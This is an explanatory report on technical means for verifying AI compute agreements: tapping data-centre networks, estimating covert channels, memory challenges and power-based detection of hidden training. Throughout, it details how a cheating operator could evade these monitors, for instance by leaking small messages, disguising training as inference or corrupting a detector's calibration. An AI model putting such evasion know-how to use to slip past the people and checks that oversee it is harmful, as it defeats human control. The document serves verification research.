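Longer messages are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker whose chip computes hashes as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip, at 2 × 10^14 a second, or 5.2 × 10^20 a month. With 200,000 possibilities for each token, the chip could try every sequence of three tokens in a month, but not every sequence of four. Real text is more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens were plausible at each point, the chip could try every sequence of six tokens in a month, or about half of those of seven. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending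 at least ten tokens in each wrapper, or hashing many frames together.

Ten tokens seems too few, because the Verifier might have a good language model, perhaps even the one that wrote the answer, and could try the most likely sequences first. If the Verifier used the model to narrow each token to ten candidates, there would be 10^10 possible sequences, and the same chip could hash them all in less than a millisecond. With 100 such tokens per hash, there would be 10^100 sequences, still far too many to try. The larger hashing window is the safer remedy, and it also saves storage.

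The wrappers offer some protection because they currently include details, such as times and identification numbers, that the Verifier would also have to guess. However, a Prover could hide messages in these details, because repeating the computation cannot show what an arbitrary identification number should have been. Cankaya and colleagues would allow rules that limit how much of this uncheckable information may leave the site. Stricter rules would make the payloads easier to check but also easier to guess, which is another reason to hash long stretches of traffic.

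### Tested parts and an untested whole

Most of the components are already on sale. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, has installed dozens of taps from the network company Arista to timestamp its traffic, according to an Arista case study cited by Cankaya and colleagues. The taps use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Military networks and high-speed traders also use network cards and security gateways built on FPGAs, and commercial models handle between 10 and 400 gigabits a second. FPGAs are also harder to sabotage at the factory, because a saboteur cannot know in advance what circuit the buyer will load.

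Hashing at the required speed should not be difficult. By the paper's estimate, twelve hashing circuits in parallel could process about 410 gigabits a second and would use 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. Other researchers have built active wardens that rewrite traffic at 100 gigabits a second and track 200,000 connections at once.

The stock-exchange taps are a good precedent for speed and for complete records, and the paper points out that traders also try to hide what they do. They are a weaker precedent for security, because an exchange controls the building where its taps are, whereas the Prover owns the data centre and may be a state with years to prepare an attack. Earlier active wardens were also designed for settings where everyone trusted their operator. Commercial use has not tested the new part of the design, which lets two hostile parties share one device.

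Cankaya and colleagues tested the arrangement only in a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. Their hypothetical site would need about 8,000 times that speed. The gap is not alarming in itself, since Python is slow and the real device would use dedicated hardware. But the simulation could show only that the logic fits together, and could not reveal flaws in real lasers or receivers. Nobody had validated a complete device when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues called for a small demonstration with one AI server, one gateway and one checking server, which security specialists would then attack.

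Later accounts describe more design work. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified explanation of the later design that Cankaya reviewed, says the design is still in early development and describes the remaining tasks as mostly engineering. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports more detailed work on taps and a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a standard intended to withstand the most capable state attackers. The gateway is simplest where network traffic is unencrypted, but a site secured to that level might encrypt nearly all of it.

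### What can still leave the site, and what never has to

Harack and colleagues warn that a Verifier could inspect everything that crossed the boundary and still not know its full meaning. This holds even after the gateway has cleaned the traffic, so Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much a Prover could still hide in it. Their figures for interrupted answers and model outputs assume a site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity. The times below show how long each channel would take to carry a one-terabyte model.

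| Covert channel | Estimated capacity | Time to send the model | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond release | About 1.9 kilobits a second on a 100-gigabit link | About 130 years | Fix the number for each connection |
| Interrupted answers presented as hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | About 20 million years | Look for unusual failure rates and add random interruptions |
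| Small variations in model outputs | About 40 megabits a second | Under 3 days | Stricter replay |

The order in which packets from different connections leave the site could carry much more information than their number. The paper doesn't estimate how much, but it proposes that the warden impose a fixed order. The Prover could then still signal by opening and closing connections, though according to the paper this would probably carry far less information.

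These estimates cover only the monitored cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, so the site also needs protection against data leaking by radio or other physical means.

If the defences work, a Prover cannot secretly send out a stolen or forbidden model, but it could still send out a short message. A secret computation might take thousands of chips for a month and produce only a design choice or a yes-or-no answer, which would fit through even the one-kilobit-a-day channel. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they cannot block every bit, and they consider heavy secret computation with very small outputs the main remaining risk.

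The gateway also does little to limit what comes in. It normalises the headers of incoming packets and hashes their payloads, but customers can write anything in a prompt, and rewriting prompts to remove hidden instructions might make the answers worse. A Prover could therefore use prompts to send instructions to a secret job inside the site.

A forbidden training run need not produce any unusual traffic at the edge of the data centre. Suppose the Prover sets aside 10,000 accelerators for such a run, uses data already stored in the building, and keeps the new model on the site's own disks while the agreement lasts. Every hash the Verifier collected during the run could be genuine, and every challenge could succeed. If the Prover later withdraws and expels the inspectors, it can use the model at once. To detect the run while it is happening, the Verifier needs evidence from inside the building,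 where 10,000 accelerators working together exchange large amounts of data and draw a lot of power.

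## Sampling traffic between machines inside the data centre

The 10,000 accelerators in a secret training run would have to exchange a lot of data. Each group of accelerators works through a different part of the training data, and after every step the groups combine their gradients, the numbers used to update each weight. The accelerators also read data from the site's disks and regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. None of this traffic has to leave the building, but most of it runs through cables that a Verifier could tap.

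*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) considers taps on two internal networks. The storage network connects the accelerators to the disks, so taps there would record which models and datasets the machines load and when they save a checkpoint. The compute network connects the accelerators to each other and carries intermediate results, such as gradients in training and activations (the numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next) in inference. A captured sample of these results contains so many numbers that it almost uniquely identifies the computation that produced it. The Verifier can compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced at that point.

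### How close to the chip

A tap records only the traffic that passes it, so a tap on a server's network cable misses data exchanged between chips inside that server. A tap closer to the chips would miss less, but the links there are much faster. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, part of the FlexHEG series), an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (NVIDIA's connection between neighbouring accelerators), and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network.

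| Placement | Approximate speed | What a tap could record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to its memory | 3 terabytes a second per H100 | Everything the chip reads from or writes to memory | The chip and its memory share one package |
| Chip to chip | 900 gigabytes a second per H100 | How several chips share one model | Proprietary links, usually copper |
| Server to network | 100 gigabytes a second | Traffic between servers | Many cables, often of an unsuitable type |
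| Rack to rack within a pod | 50 gigabytes a second per link | Traffic between racks | Little spare light in the fibres |
| Pod to pod | 50 gigabytes a second per link, 256 links per pod | Gradients from runs that span several pods | Too much data to keep |
| Pod to storage | Averages far below the peaks | Models and data loaded, checkpoints saved | Short, intense bursts |

A pod is a group of racks wired together as one unit, often with a few hundred accelerators. Baker and colleagues consider taps on individual chips very difficult because they would require modifying some of the most advanced components in the building. Cankaya and colleagues mention proposals for monitors built into the memory, but these would need new hardware. Server connections are slower, have more open specifications and are easier to replace.

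Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. The drive would fill in ten seconds on a server connection running at 100 gigabytes a second, and in a third of a second at the H100's memory speed. The Verifier therefore has to sample the traffic or process it as it passes.

Copper cables connect machines up to a few metres apart. Tapping them requires electronics that read the signal and send it on, whereas a simple splitter can copy the light from a fibre. Cankaya considers two ways to tap copper. The manufacturer could modify the switch chips to copy some of the traffic, or engineers could insert retimers, devices that clean up a signal partway along a cable. A retimer delays data by about 60 billionths of a second on each pass, which is significant on these links. Both options require the manufacturer's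 help and at least a year of preparation.

### Pods for inference, wider coverage for training

For inference, the Verifier often doesn't need to tap the fastest links. A large model must be spread across many accelerators, which constantly exchange activations, but each copy of the model needs only a limited number of accelerators. DeepSeek used groups of four servers to process prompts and groups of 18 to generate answers, with eight accelerators in each server. One pod sold by the manufacturer Supermicro has 32 servers and 256 accelerators, so it could hold one group of each kind.

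Cankaya's system overview proposes treating such a pod as a sealed site, with taps only on the cables that enter and leave it. Prompts, answers and model files would cross a tap, but activations would stay inside. Cankaya calculates from DeepSeek's figures that the Supermicro pod would send out 385,000 tokens a second, or about 0.77 gigabits a second including the wrappers. The links between that pod and others can carry over 250,000 times as much, at 204,800 gigabits a second counting both directions.

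A large training run on the 10,000 accelerators would span about 40 pods of this size, with gradients passing between the pods at every step. The Verifier could draw a single perimeter around all 40, but the taps would then record only the traffic entering and leaving the group. To check the training while it happened, the Verifier would need to sample the links between pods or tap the storage network. If the Prover had declared these pods as separate inference services, the Prover would have to explain any heavy traffic between them.

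Scher and Thiergart doubt that the pattern of traffic within a server can reveal whether chips are training a model or running one, because both kinds of work divide models among chips in similar ways. They also doubt that the number of chips in a job would help, since a state could split a large job into smaller ones that look innocent. They mention a stricter arrangement in which one group of chips holds a model's early layers, another holds its later layers, and the network lets data flow only forwards. This would block training, which also needs to send gradients backwards. But the arrangement probably needs custom network equipment, and a model that writes text needs at least a narrow return path, because each new token goes back to the first layer.

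Larger pods weaken the case for taps between pods. Google's can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya warns that a frontier training run could take place entirely inside one without its traffic crossing a tap. NVIDIA already connects 72 accelerators by copper in a single rack and plans a 576-chip version, which Cankaya thinks could train a model at today's frontier. That would be a lot for one rack, which would have to match about 6,400 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate to perform GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Still, an optical tap between racks can record less as more accelerators are connected within each rack.

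The storage network would still provide evidence in such cases. A secret run has to read its data from somewhere, and its operators will want to save checkpoints in case a machine fails. Cankaya believes taps could hash all storage traffic while the Prover keeps the data. In DeepSeek's file system, this traffic averages about 3 gigabytes a second but peaks at about 40. Several pods could share one set of hashing devices if the Prover avoided using every storage link at full speed at once. However, many servers also have their own drives, and data on those drives need not cross the storage network.

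### Splitting the light

An optical tap diverts some of the light in a fibre, which leaves a weaker signal for the machine at the other end. Engineers measure this loss in decibels, and a loss of 3 decibels halves the power. Every connector and stretch of fibre adds to the loss, and the link fails if the total is too large.

Cankaya gives enough detail for a worked example. A common type of 400-gigabit link can lose 2.7 decibels under the stricter of two limits. Suppose it has four connectors and 100 metres of fibre, and a splitter diverts 10% of the light:

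- The connectors lose 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 decibels.
- The fibre loses 0.04.
- The splitter loses 0.46 for the diverted light, up to 0.2 through imperfections and 0.1 where technicians join it to the fibre, or 0.76 in total.

The link loses 2.2 decibels, leaving a margin of 0.5 decibels, the lowest that Cankaya considers marginally workable. Removing two connectors would add 0.7 decibels to the margin.

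Some working links have much less spare optical power than the specification suggests. Received power varies widely in measurements from Meta's data centres, and Cankaya expects even half a decibel of extra loss to cause noticeably more failures across a large site. A brief interruption on one link can disrupt a training job running on thousands of accelerators. Diverting 5% of the light instead of 10% would weaken the working signal less but halve the light reaching the tap. A good ordinary receiver can read a 10% copy if the transmitter is strong enough, but a 5% copy would probably require a more sensitive detector and, on the next generation of faster links, probably an amplifier as well.

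These figures apply to single-mode fibre, which has a very narrow core and usually connects pods to each other. Many shorter links use multimode fibre, whose wider core allows cheaper lasers. Cankaya does not expect passive taps to work on multimode fibre, because the copied signal is too weak and no suitable amplifier exists. Google's newest pods are also difficult to tap, because they send light in both directions along one fibre and already lose much of the permitted power in their optical switches. The industry is moving towards single-mode fibre, which should make tapping easier in new buildings.

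### Recording a small random sample

Cankaya would put a splitter on all 256 links that leave a pod, so that every link between pods is tapped. The copies go to an optical switch, which connects one link at a time to a recorder, chosen at random so that the Prover cannot predict it. The Prover's machines label each transfer with the job, the layer of the model and the training step, so that the airgapped cluster can later repeat the right part of the declared job and compare its numbers with the recorded ones. A secret job would have to carry false labels, and repeating the declared job would not reproduce the secret job's data.

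At the edge, the Verifier keeps hashes and the Prover keeps the data. The compute network carries too much data for the Prover to keep, and a repeated calculation may differ slightly in its last digits, which changes the hash completely. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps store the sampled numbers instead of their hashes. The monitoring equipment would then contain pieces of the Prover's secret models and would need to be protected accordingly.

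Taps on the optical compute network would add an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% to the upfront cost of the data centre. The lower figure assumes a recorder costing about $25,000 per pod, including $10,000 to $15,000 for the optical switch and $5,000 for a processor. It also assumes a pod price of $12 million, which Cankaya bases on an estimate of $9.3 billion for xAI's 200,000-GPU Colossus 1 site. Costs rise towards the upper figure for links deeper inside the pod, where the site may have to replace the devices that send and receive light. Storage taps would add about 0.3% to 0.5%. All these figures cover only parts and leave out the physical security needed to stop the Prover from routing cables around the taps.

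They also leave out long-term storage of the samples. Cankaya assumes a sampling rate of 0.01%, or about 20 gigabits a second for a pod whose links are fully busy. That adds up to about 220 terabytes a day. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, storing a year of samples would take about €1.4 million of disks per pod, more than a tenth of the pod's price. To avoid this cost, the Verifier would have to sample less or delete samples soon after checking them.

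Sampling a smaller fraction of the traffic should be acceptable because, as with the Prover's records, the number of independent samples matters more than the fraction they cover. But a Prover could design a secret job to exchange as little data as possible. A job that does 1% of the computing could then produce less than 1% of the traffic, and random samples would be less likely to include it.

### Deciding whether only the declared code ran

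If a sample matches the declared job, the Verifier knows that the job could have produced that data. Baker and colleagues also wanted to establish that the accelerators ran the declared code and nothing else. They proposed using taps to record random samples of everything that enters and leaves each accelerator, including its kernels, the small programs that tell the chip which calculations to perform. The Verifier would first re-run some kernels on trusted chips to confirm that the kernels do what the Prover says. It would then have to connect the kernels to the declared program.

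The program might multiply some activations by a table of weights, add a constant and replace negative results with zero. A compiler, the software that turns programs into kernels, might combine all three steps in one kernel or divide the multiplication among eight chips. The top-down approach uses a compiler trusted by both parties to work out which kernels and data the declared program should produce, then compares these with the record. The bottom-up approach tries to reconstruct the program from the recorded kernels. Baker and colleagues credit the bottom-up idea to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024).

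Baker and colleagues called this step an unsolved problem in 2025. One difficulty is that almost any AI job consists largely of matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator viewed alone may appear to be doing standard arithmetic, so the Verifier also needs to know how data move between chips. Another difficulty is that some programs choose their next step according to the data. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends different tokens to different parts of the network, so nobody can list every operation in advance. Rice's theorem also rules out any general method for deciding from a program's text how it will behave, though this may not matter much for the limited kinds of program that AI chips run.

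Petrie and Aarne would avoid some of these difficulties by having the Prover declare each operation as it happens. A monitoring device would recalculate a random part of each result and check that it matches. The list of operations would be much smaller than the data. If each accelerator ran ten kernels a second and each kernel took one kilobyte to describe, 100,000 accelerators would produce one gigabyte of descriptions a second. But the device would have to be close to the chip, because the server's own processor sends the kernels to the accelerator and a tap between servers would not normally record them.

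To sample this traffic, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a device placed on the only path by which data and instructions reach an accelerator. The interlock and the accelerator would sit inside a tamper-evident enclosure. The easiest version to add to existing machines would replace the network card. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers. An interlock can block traffic as well as record it, but it has to match the speed of the link, and large cloud companies would have to replace network hardware they designed themselves.

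Interlocks could also stop a Prover from presenting one large training run as several unrelated small ones. Each interlock would label outgoing data with a list of the accelerators that contributed to it and the number of operations each had performed. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the interlocks passed on only a running total, A's interlock would add the 3,000 received from B to A's own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting A's operations twice. With a separate entry for each chip, it would get the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

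Software that checks kernels has improved, although it was developed for a different purpose. *ProofWright* (2025) describes AI agents that write mathematical proofs about kernels for NVIDIA chips. On a set of test problems, the system proved that up to 74% of the kernels were free of certain memory and timing errors, and that 14% performed the same calculation as a reference program. The second result is closer to what the top-down approach needs. But the tests covered individual kernels, and a Verifier would have to check a whole site while a Prover tried to mislead it.

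A less ambitious option is to have software, perhaps including a language model, search the logs for suspicious patterns. Petrie and Aarne expect both false alarms and missed violations, and a Prover could practise against the software until it learned to evade detection. The Prover would still risk being caught years later if better software examined the same logs.

### When the internal links are encrypted

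Internal taps are of little use if nobody can decrypt what they record. Cankaya's workshop report raised encryption as a possible conflict with Security Level 5, and the later study of taps discusses how to deal with it. Most frontier AI computing in early 2026 ran on unencrypted internal networks, according to that study, and chips from Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the links between accelerators. NVIDIA was moving towards encrypting all such links, although Cankaya did not expect low-overhead encryption between servers before NVIDIA's Rubin generation of chips.

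How to decrypt the sampled traffic depends on who holds the keys. If the server's operator has them, the Prover can store them for the airgapped cluster, as it would at the edge. Confidential computing makes this harder because it is designed to hide the keys from the operator. Once the chips delete a temporary key, neither the Prover nor the manufacturer can recover it. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing keys only to chips the Prover oversees or, if the hardware doesn't allow this, not using confidential computing in normal operation. An active tap could also decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passed, but this would add complexity and delay.

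Cankaya argues that leaving the links unencrypted need not expose customers' data, because taps at the edge would detect an operator who tried to send it out. This is weaker protection than encryption. The taps would detect a theft only after it happened, and they would miss somebody who put an unauthorised splitter on an internal fibre and carried the recordings away, an attack that encryption is meant to defeat.

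With an interlock, the links could stay encrypted, because the device would read the data before encrypting it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic would take work equal to about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for the wider network, 3% for NVLink and 11% for the chip's own memory. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might be more efficient.

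### Asking a machine what it holds in memory

Network taps record data as it travels between machines, while a memory challenge tests what a machine is storing. The Verifier asks for something the machine can return quickly only if it already holds the right data, such as a random part of a model that the Prover says is loaded there, and times the reply.

According to Cankaya's overview, timing matters because a server takes about 70 to 200 billionths of a second to read its own main memory but one to two millionths to fetch data from another server. On a well-tuned connection, reply times vary randomly by only about a tenth of the fetch time. The measuring device would have to sit at the server's network connection, because a longer route would add more variation.

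A Verifier can also use challenges to show that a machine has no spare memory. It fills the memory with random numbers, which no program can compress, and then asks for randomly chosen parts of them back. If the Prover has kept a hidden model, some of the numbers will not fit, and it will have to fetch them from somewhere slower. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours, during which the machines could do nothing else. After that, the pod would contain only what arrived over its tapped cables and what its chips computed from it.

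Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested a version of this on an H100 in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). They stored 60 gigabytes of random data in the chip's memory and sent challenges at unpredictable times. To answer, the chip had to calculate a hash that depended on reading the stored data in an unpredictable order. When they moved the data to the server's main memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. This is plausible, since moving 60 gigabytes at 128 gigabytes a second takes about half a second. When they loaded a language model too large to fit beside the test data, some of the data spilled into main memory, which caused a detectable delay.

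The test used little extra power and hardly slowed the chip's other work, but it took up most of the chip's memory. So a Verifier would struggle to run it all the time on chips that serve large models, though it might suit chips that the Prover has declared idle. Monfared and colleagues also gave the chip a constant stream of puzzles, which took longer to solve when a language model was running on the same chip. But most of these puzzles slowed the legitimate work too.

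The experiment showed a clear difference between two arrangements the researchers had set up themselves. They did not set a threshold for failing the test or measure how often it would give false alarms or miss violations. Their method also allows another chip of the same model to answer for the one being challenged. A Prover with 100,000 identical accelerators could exploit this unless the Verifier challenged many of them at once or disconnected them from each other during the test.

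Even a perfect memory challenge would not expose a Prover that used a declared model for undeclared work, because the memory would contain exactly what the Prover had declared, but the extra work would still draw power and give off heat.

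## Estimating computing work from power and other analog sensors

A chip draws more electricity when it does more work, whichever model it runs, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. The Verifier can measure both the electricity and the heat without relying on the Prover's software. Total energy gives some indication of how much computing the chips did. Rapid changes in power, which need different instruments to measure, can help show what kind of work it was.

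### What the sensors measure and where they go

An electricity meter measures voltage and current, multiplies them to get power, and adds up the power over time to get energy. Temperature sensors in the cooling air or water track heat, though they respond slowly. Baker and colleagues suggest checking meter readings against heat emissions and cooling equipment, because a hidden cable or generator could supply machines that the meters do not cover.

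Electromagnetic probes pick up the fields that electric currents create. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a Rogowski coil, which wraps around a power cable and produces a signal when the current changes. They took about ten million readings a second, far more than an ordinary meter can take. But the coil produces no signal when the current is steady, so it cannot measure total energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, suggest that an antenna beside the rack might reveal the chips' clock speed, though they do not consider this ready for use.

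| Placement | Equipment | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | A few standard electricity meters | Total energy, and rhythms that thousands of chips share | Cooling and other equipment use the same supply |
| Rack | A meter on each rack's supply | Which racks are busy and how much they draw | Fans, processors and network equipment add to the reading |
| Server | A meter on the unit that distributes power to the server | Hours during which a small group of accelerators is active | Many more meters to install and protect |
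| Chip | A current probe, or a device between the chip and its power supply | Separate phases of a calculation | Thousands of sensors, and possibly a changed server design |

Suppose each rack at the illustrative site holds 72 accelerators and draws 120 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.67 kW per accelerator, including its share of the rack's other equipment. The site has about 1,390 racks, which together draw 167 megawatts. If a single meter for all the racks reads 1% too low, it misses as much power as 1,000 accelerators draw. The same error on one rack's meter misses less than one accelerator's draw. With a sensor closer to the chip, the Verifier also doesn't have to estimate how much power the fans and processors used.

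However, finer sensors can reveal the Prover's secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of neural networks from a GPU's magnetic field. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, warns that power and electromagnetic signals can expose a model's parameters or input data. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the recordings on site, where inspectors could examine them under the Prover's supervision.

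### A busy chip may do little useful work

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the software suits that hardware. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory is active but does little arithmetic.

A chip may also do the same arithmetic twice. In training, a forward pass calculates the model's output, and a backward pass calculates how to change the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so the software often discards and recalculates them. Model utilisation counts only the operations the job requires, while hardware utilisation also counts the repeated ones.

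For example, a chip with a peak rate of 1,000 trillion operations a second might do 120 trillion operations in one second for the forward pass and 240 trillion for the backward pass, which needs about twice as many. Its model utilisation is 360/1,000, or 36%. If it also repeats the whole forward pass in that second, it executes 480 trillion operations, and its hardware utilisation is 48%. The repeated operations also draw power.

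### Counting active hours

Baker and colleagues describe three methods of comparing measurements with declared work. The simplest counts the hours during which the accelerators were active and assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently. A meter on each server's supply could provide the count, if it ran continuously or at times the Prover could not predict. The Verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

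hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed model utilisation).

A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. If the Prover declares a job of 1.8 × 10^21 operations and the Verifier assumes 50% utilisation, the job accounts for 1,000 accelerator-hours. If the meters show 1,250 active accelerator-hours, 250 are unaccounted for.

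The Prover gains nothing by running the declared job slowly, because the Verifier allows only the time that efficient code would take. But it could pad the job with duplicate or useless operations to get a larger time allowance. The meters cannot detect this padding, so the Verifier has to find it by checking the declared work. The Prover could also cheat by running the job more efficiently than the Verifier assumed. At 60% utilisation, the same job would take 833 hours, leaving 167 hours for secret work.

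The Verifier could assume 60% from the start, but an honest Prover that managed only 40% would then be unable to explain 417 of its 1,250 hours. Baker and colleagues would base the assumption on the best results similar systems achieve in practice, and would help inefficient operators improve their code, perhaps with compensation. They say training commonly reaches about 50%. The method is less suitable for services that sacrifice throughput to answer customers quickly.

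The Verifier also needs to know the chip's true peak rate. A manufacturer in the Prover's country might understate what its chips can do, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with reference chips or examining its internal structure.

### Converting energy into operations

A more ambitious method estimates how many operations the chips executed by multiplying the measured energy by the number of operations they should perform per joule. The Verifier then compares this estimate with the declared model operations, plus an allowance for repeated work. For example, a job that repeats its whole forward pass executes four operations for every three it needs, so the Verifier would expect a job with 1.8 × 10^21 declared operations to execute 2.4 × 10^21.

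A Prover that claimed this allowance but stored its intermediate results could spend the other 0.6 × 10^21 operations on a secret job. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a cap on the allowance. Banning repeated work entirely would prevent this evasion but make honest training much less efficient. It would also conflict with the assumption that training ran as fast as possible, since the fastest method often repeats work. Inference normally repeats no work, so the cap would be easier to apply there.

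The larger problem is that the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, and found a range of about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic used about 13 times as much energy as 8-bit. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Clock speed also affects the energy, but they could not control it and instead estimated a factor of 1.5 from the physics of the chip.

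Even if the Verifier confirms that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic, the cost can be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Suppose the declared work takes 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. It would draw 287 watts with the most expensive values and 144 watts with the cheapest. A Verifier that does not know the values must accept the higher figure, which leaves 143 watts for a cheat to use. Uncertainty about the chip's background power adds another 41 watts. Hidden 8-bit operations can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the 184 watts would pay for about 360 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. (The total can exceed the 16-bit capacity because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.)

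This worst case is too pessimistic, since the lowest-energy hidden operations only multiplied zeros and did no useful computation. It also assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at the same time. When Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same energy, they hid work equal to at most 41% of the chip's capacity, which is still far above a detection target of a few percent.

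Running the declared work again would help more than buying a better meter. The Verifier would then know which values the chip multiplied and could measure the energy used to multiply them. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that this reduces the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34 if the Verifier uses similar chips and knows the original clock speed. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1. The worst case falls to 0.059 if the Verifier can also assume that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as the transformer calculations they measured, and that the chip's background power matched that of a working chip. Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, assumed a perfect meter, and did not extend the result to many chips.

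A mixture of chips gives the Prover another way to cheat. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. In a given period, the first can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The Prover declares 100 units of each job and claims to have run each on the server that is slower at it. It actually runs each job on the faster server and keeps the extra 100 units of A and 100 of B. The Verifier can prevent this by requiring the Prover to assign jobs to servers efficiently.

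### Recognising the declared work

Baker and colleagues' remaining method also counts active hours, but only those whose physical signals match a job that the Verifier has checked. The signals might include changes in power or in the amount of data entering and leaving the chip. The Verifier could learn the expected pattern by running the job on its own hardware, or the Prover could calculate it. A new technique that made a job unusually fast might change its pattern, so this check could also catch a Prover that exceeded the assumed utilisation. Baker and colleagues worry that a Prover could finish the job early while reproducing its usual signal for the full time. They propose testing whether such imitation is feasible and adding further measurements if it is.

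Most experiments have tested whether a chip is training a model at all, which is an easier question. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including idling. From 930 five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the current dips when the chip updates the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic circuits do less.

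Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the models for which they report the slowdown. The software detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of the one being tested. The fourth disguise mixed long stretches of inference with brief periods of low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added weights. The software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule based on the dip in current raised detection to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for this disguise, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle a new one. Their inference recordings also covered only prompt processing, whereas a real service spends much of its time generating answers.

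Results from one chip may not apply to others, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides encouraging evidence that similar signals appear on different chips. It used readings from the chips' own sensors, across nine GPU models and 162 workloads, to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On a GPU model that the software had not learned from, accuracy was at least 99.4% for undisguised work. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied the software. A Prover that controls the sensors could also falsify the readings.

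### Testing a match with declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) came closer to what Baker and colleagues proposed. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. The software learned only these patterns and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training inserted into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

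The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. At the same rate, 100,000 monitored accelerators would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The Verifier could investigate only alarms that occurred on many chips at once, though this would make small or scattered jobs harder to catch. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, because the software flagged non-AI work just as readily as training.

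The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the monitor and another to set the threshold for how unusual a signal must be to raise an alarm. When both sets contained only answer generation, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so a Verifier would have noticed the fault. When Kimpson added idling to the threshold set but not the training set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working correctly.

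A Prover could cause a similar failure by training a model while the Verifier makes the recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold completely hid one disguised run. Kimpson therefore recommends that the Verifier witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles what a cheat might run. The recordings should also cover several days, because a monitor using a short reference recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of answer generation on other days.

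These results are promising for a small, fixed set of declared jobs. A commercial site may serve many models under changing demand, and the Verifier would need recordings of each model. Kimpson did not test how the method scales, or test it against disguises that adapt to the detector, which a determined Prover would use.

### Finding a training rhythm in the site's power supply

A large training run can produce a pattern in a site's power draw that even a distant meter records. The accelerators all calculate and then exchange gradients at the same time, usually about once a second, and their power drops by about 30% during the exchange. If 10,000 of a site's 100,000 accelerators each draw 300 W less at the same moment, the site's power falls by 3 MW. If the other 90,000 also vary by 300 W but at unrelated times, most of their variations cancel, and their combined power typically varies by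 300 × √90,000 W, or 90 kW. In practice the variations would cancel less completely, because changes in customer demand affect many machines at once.

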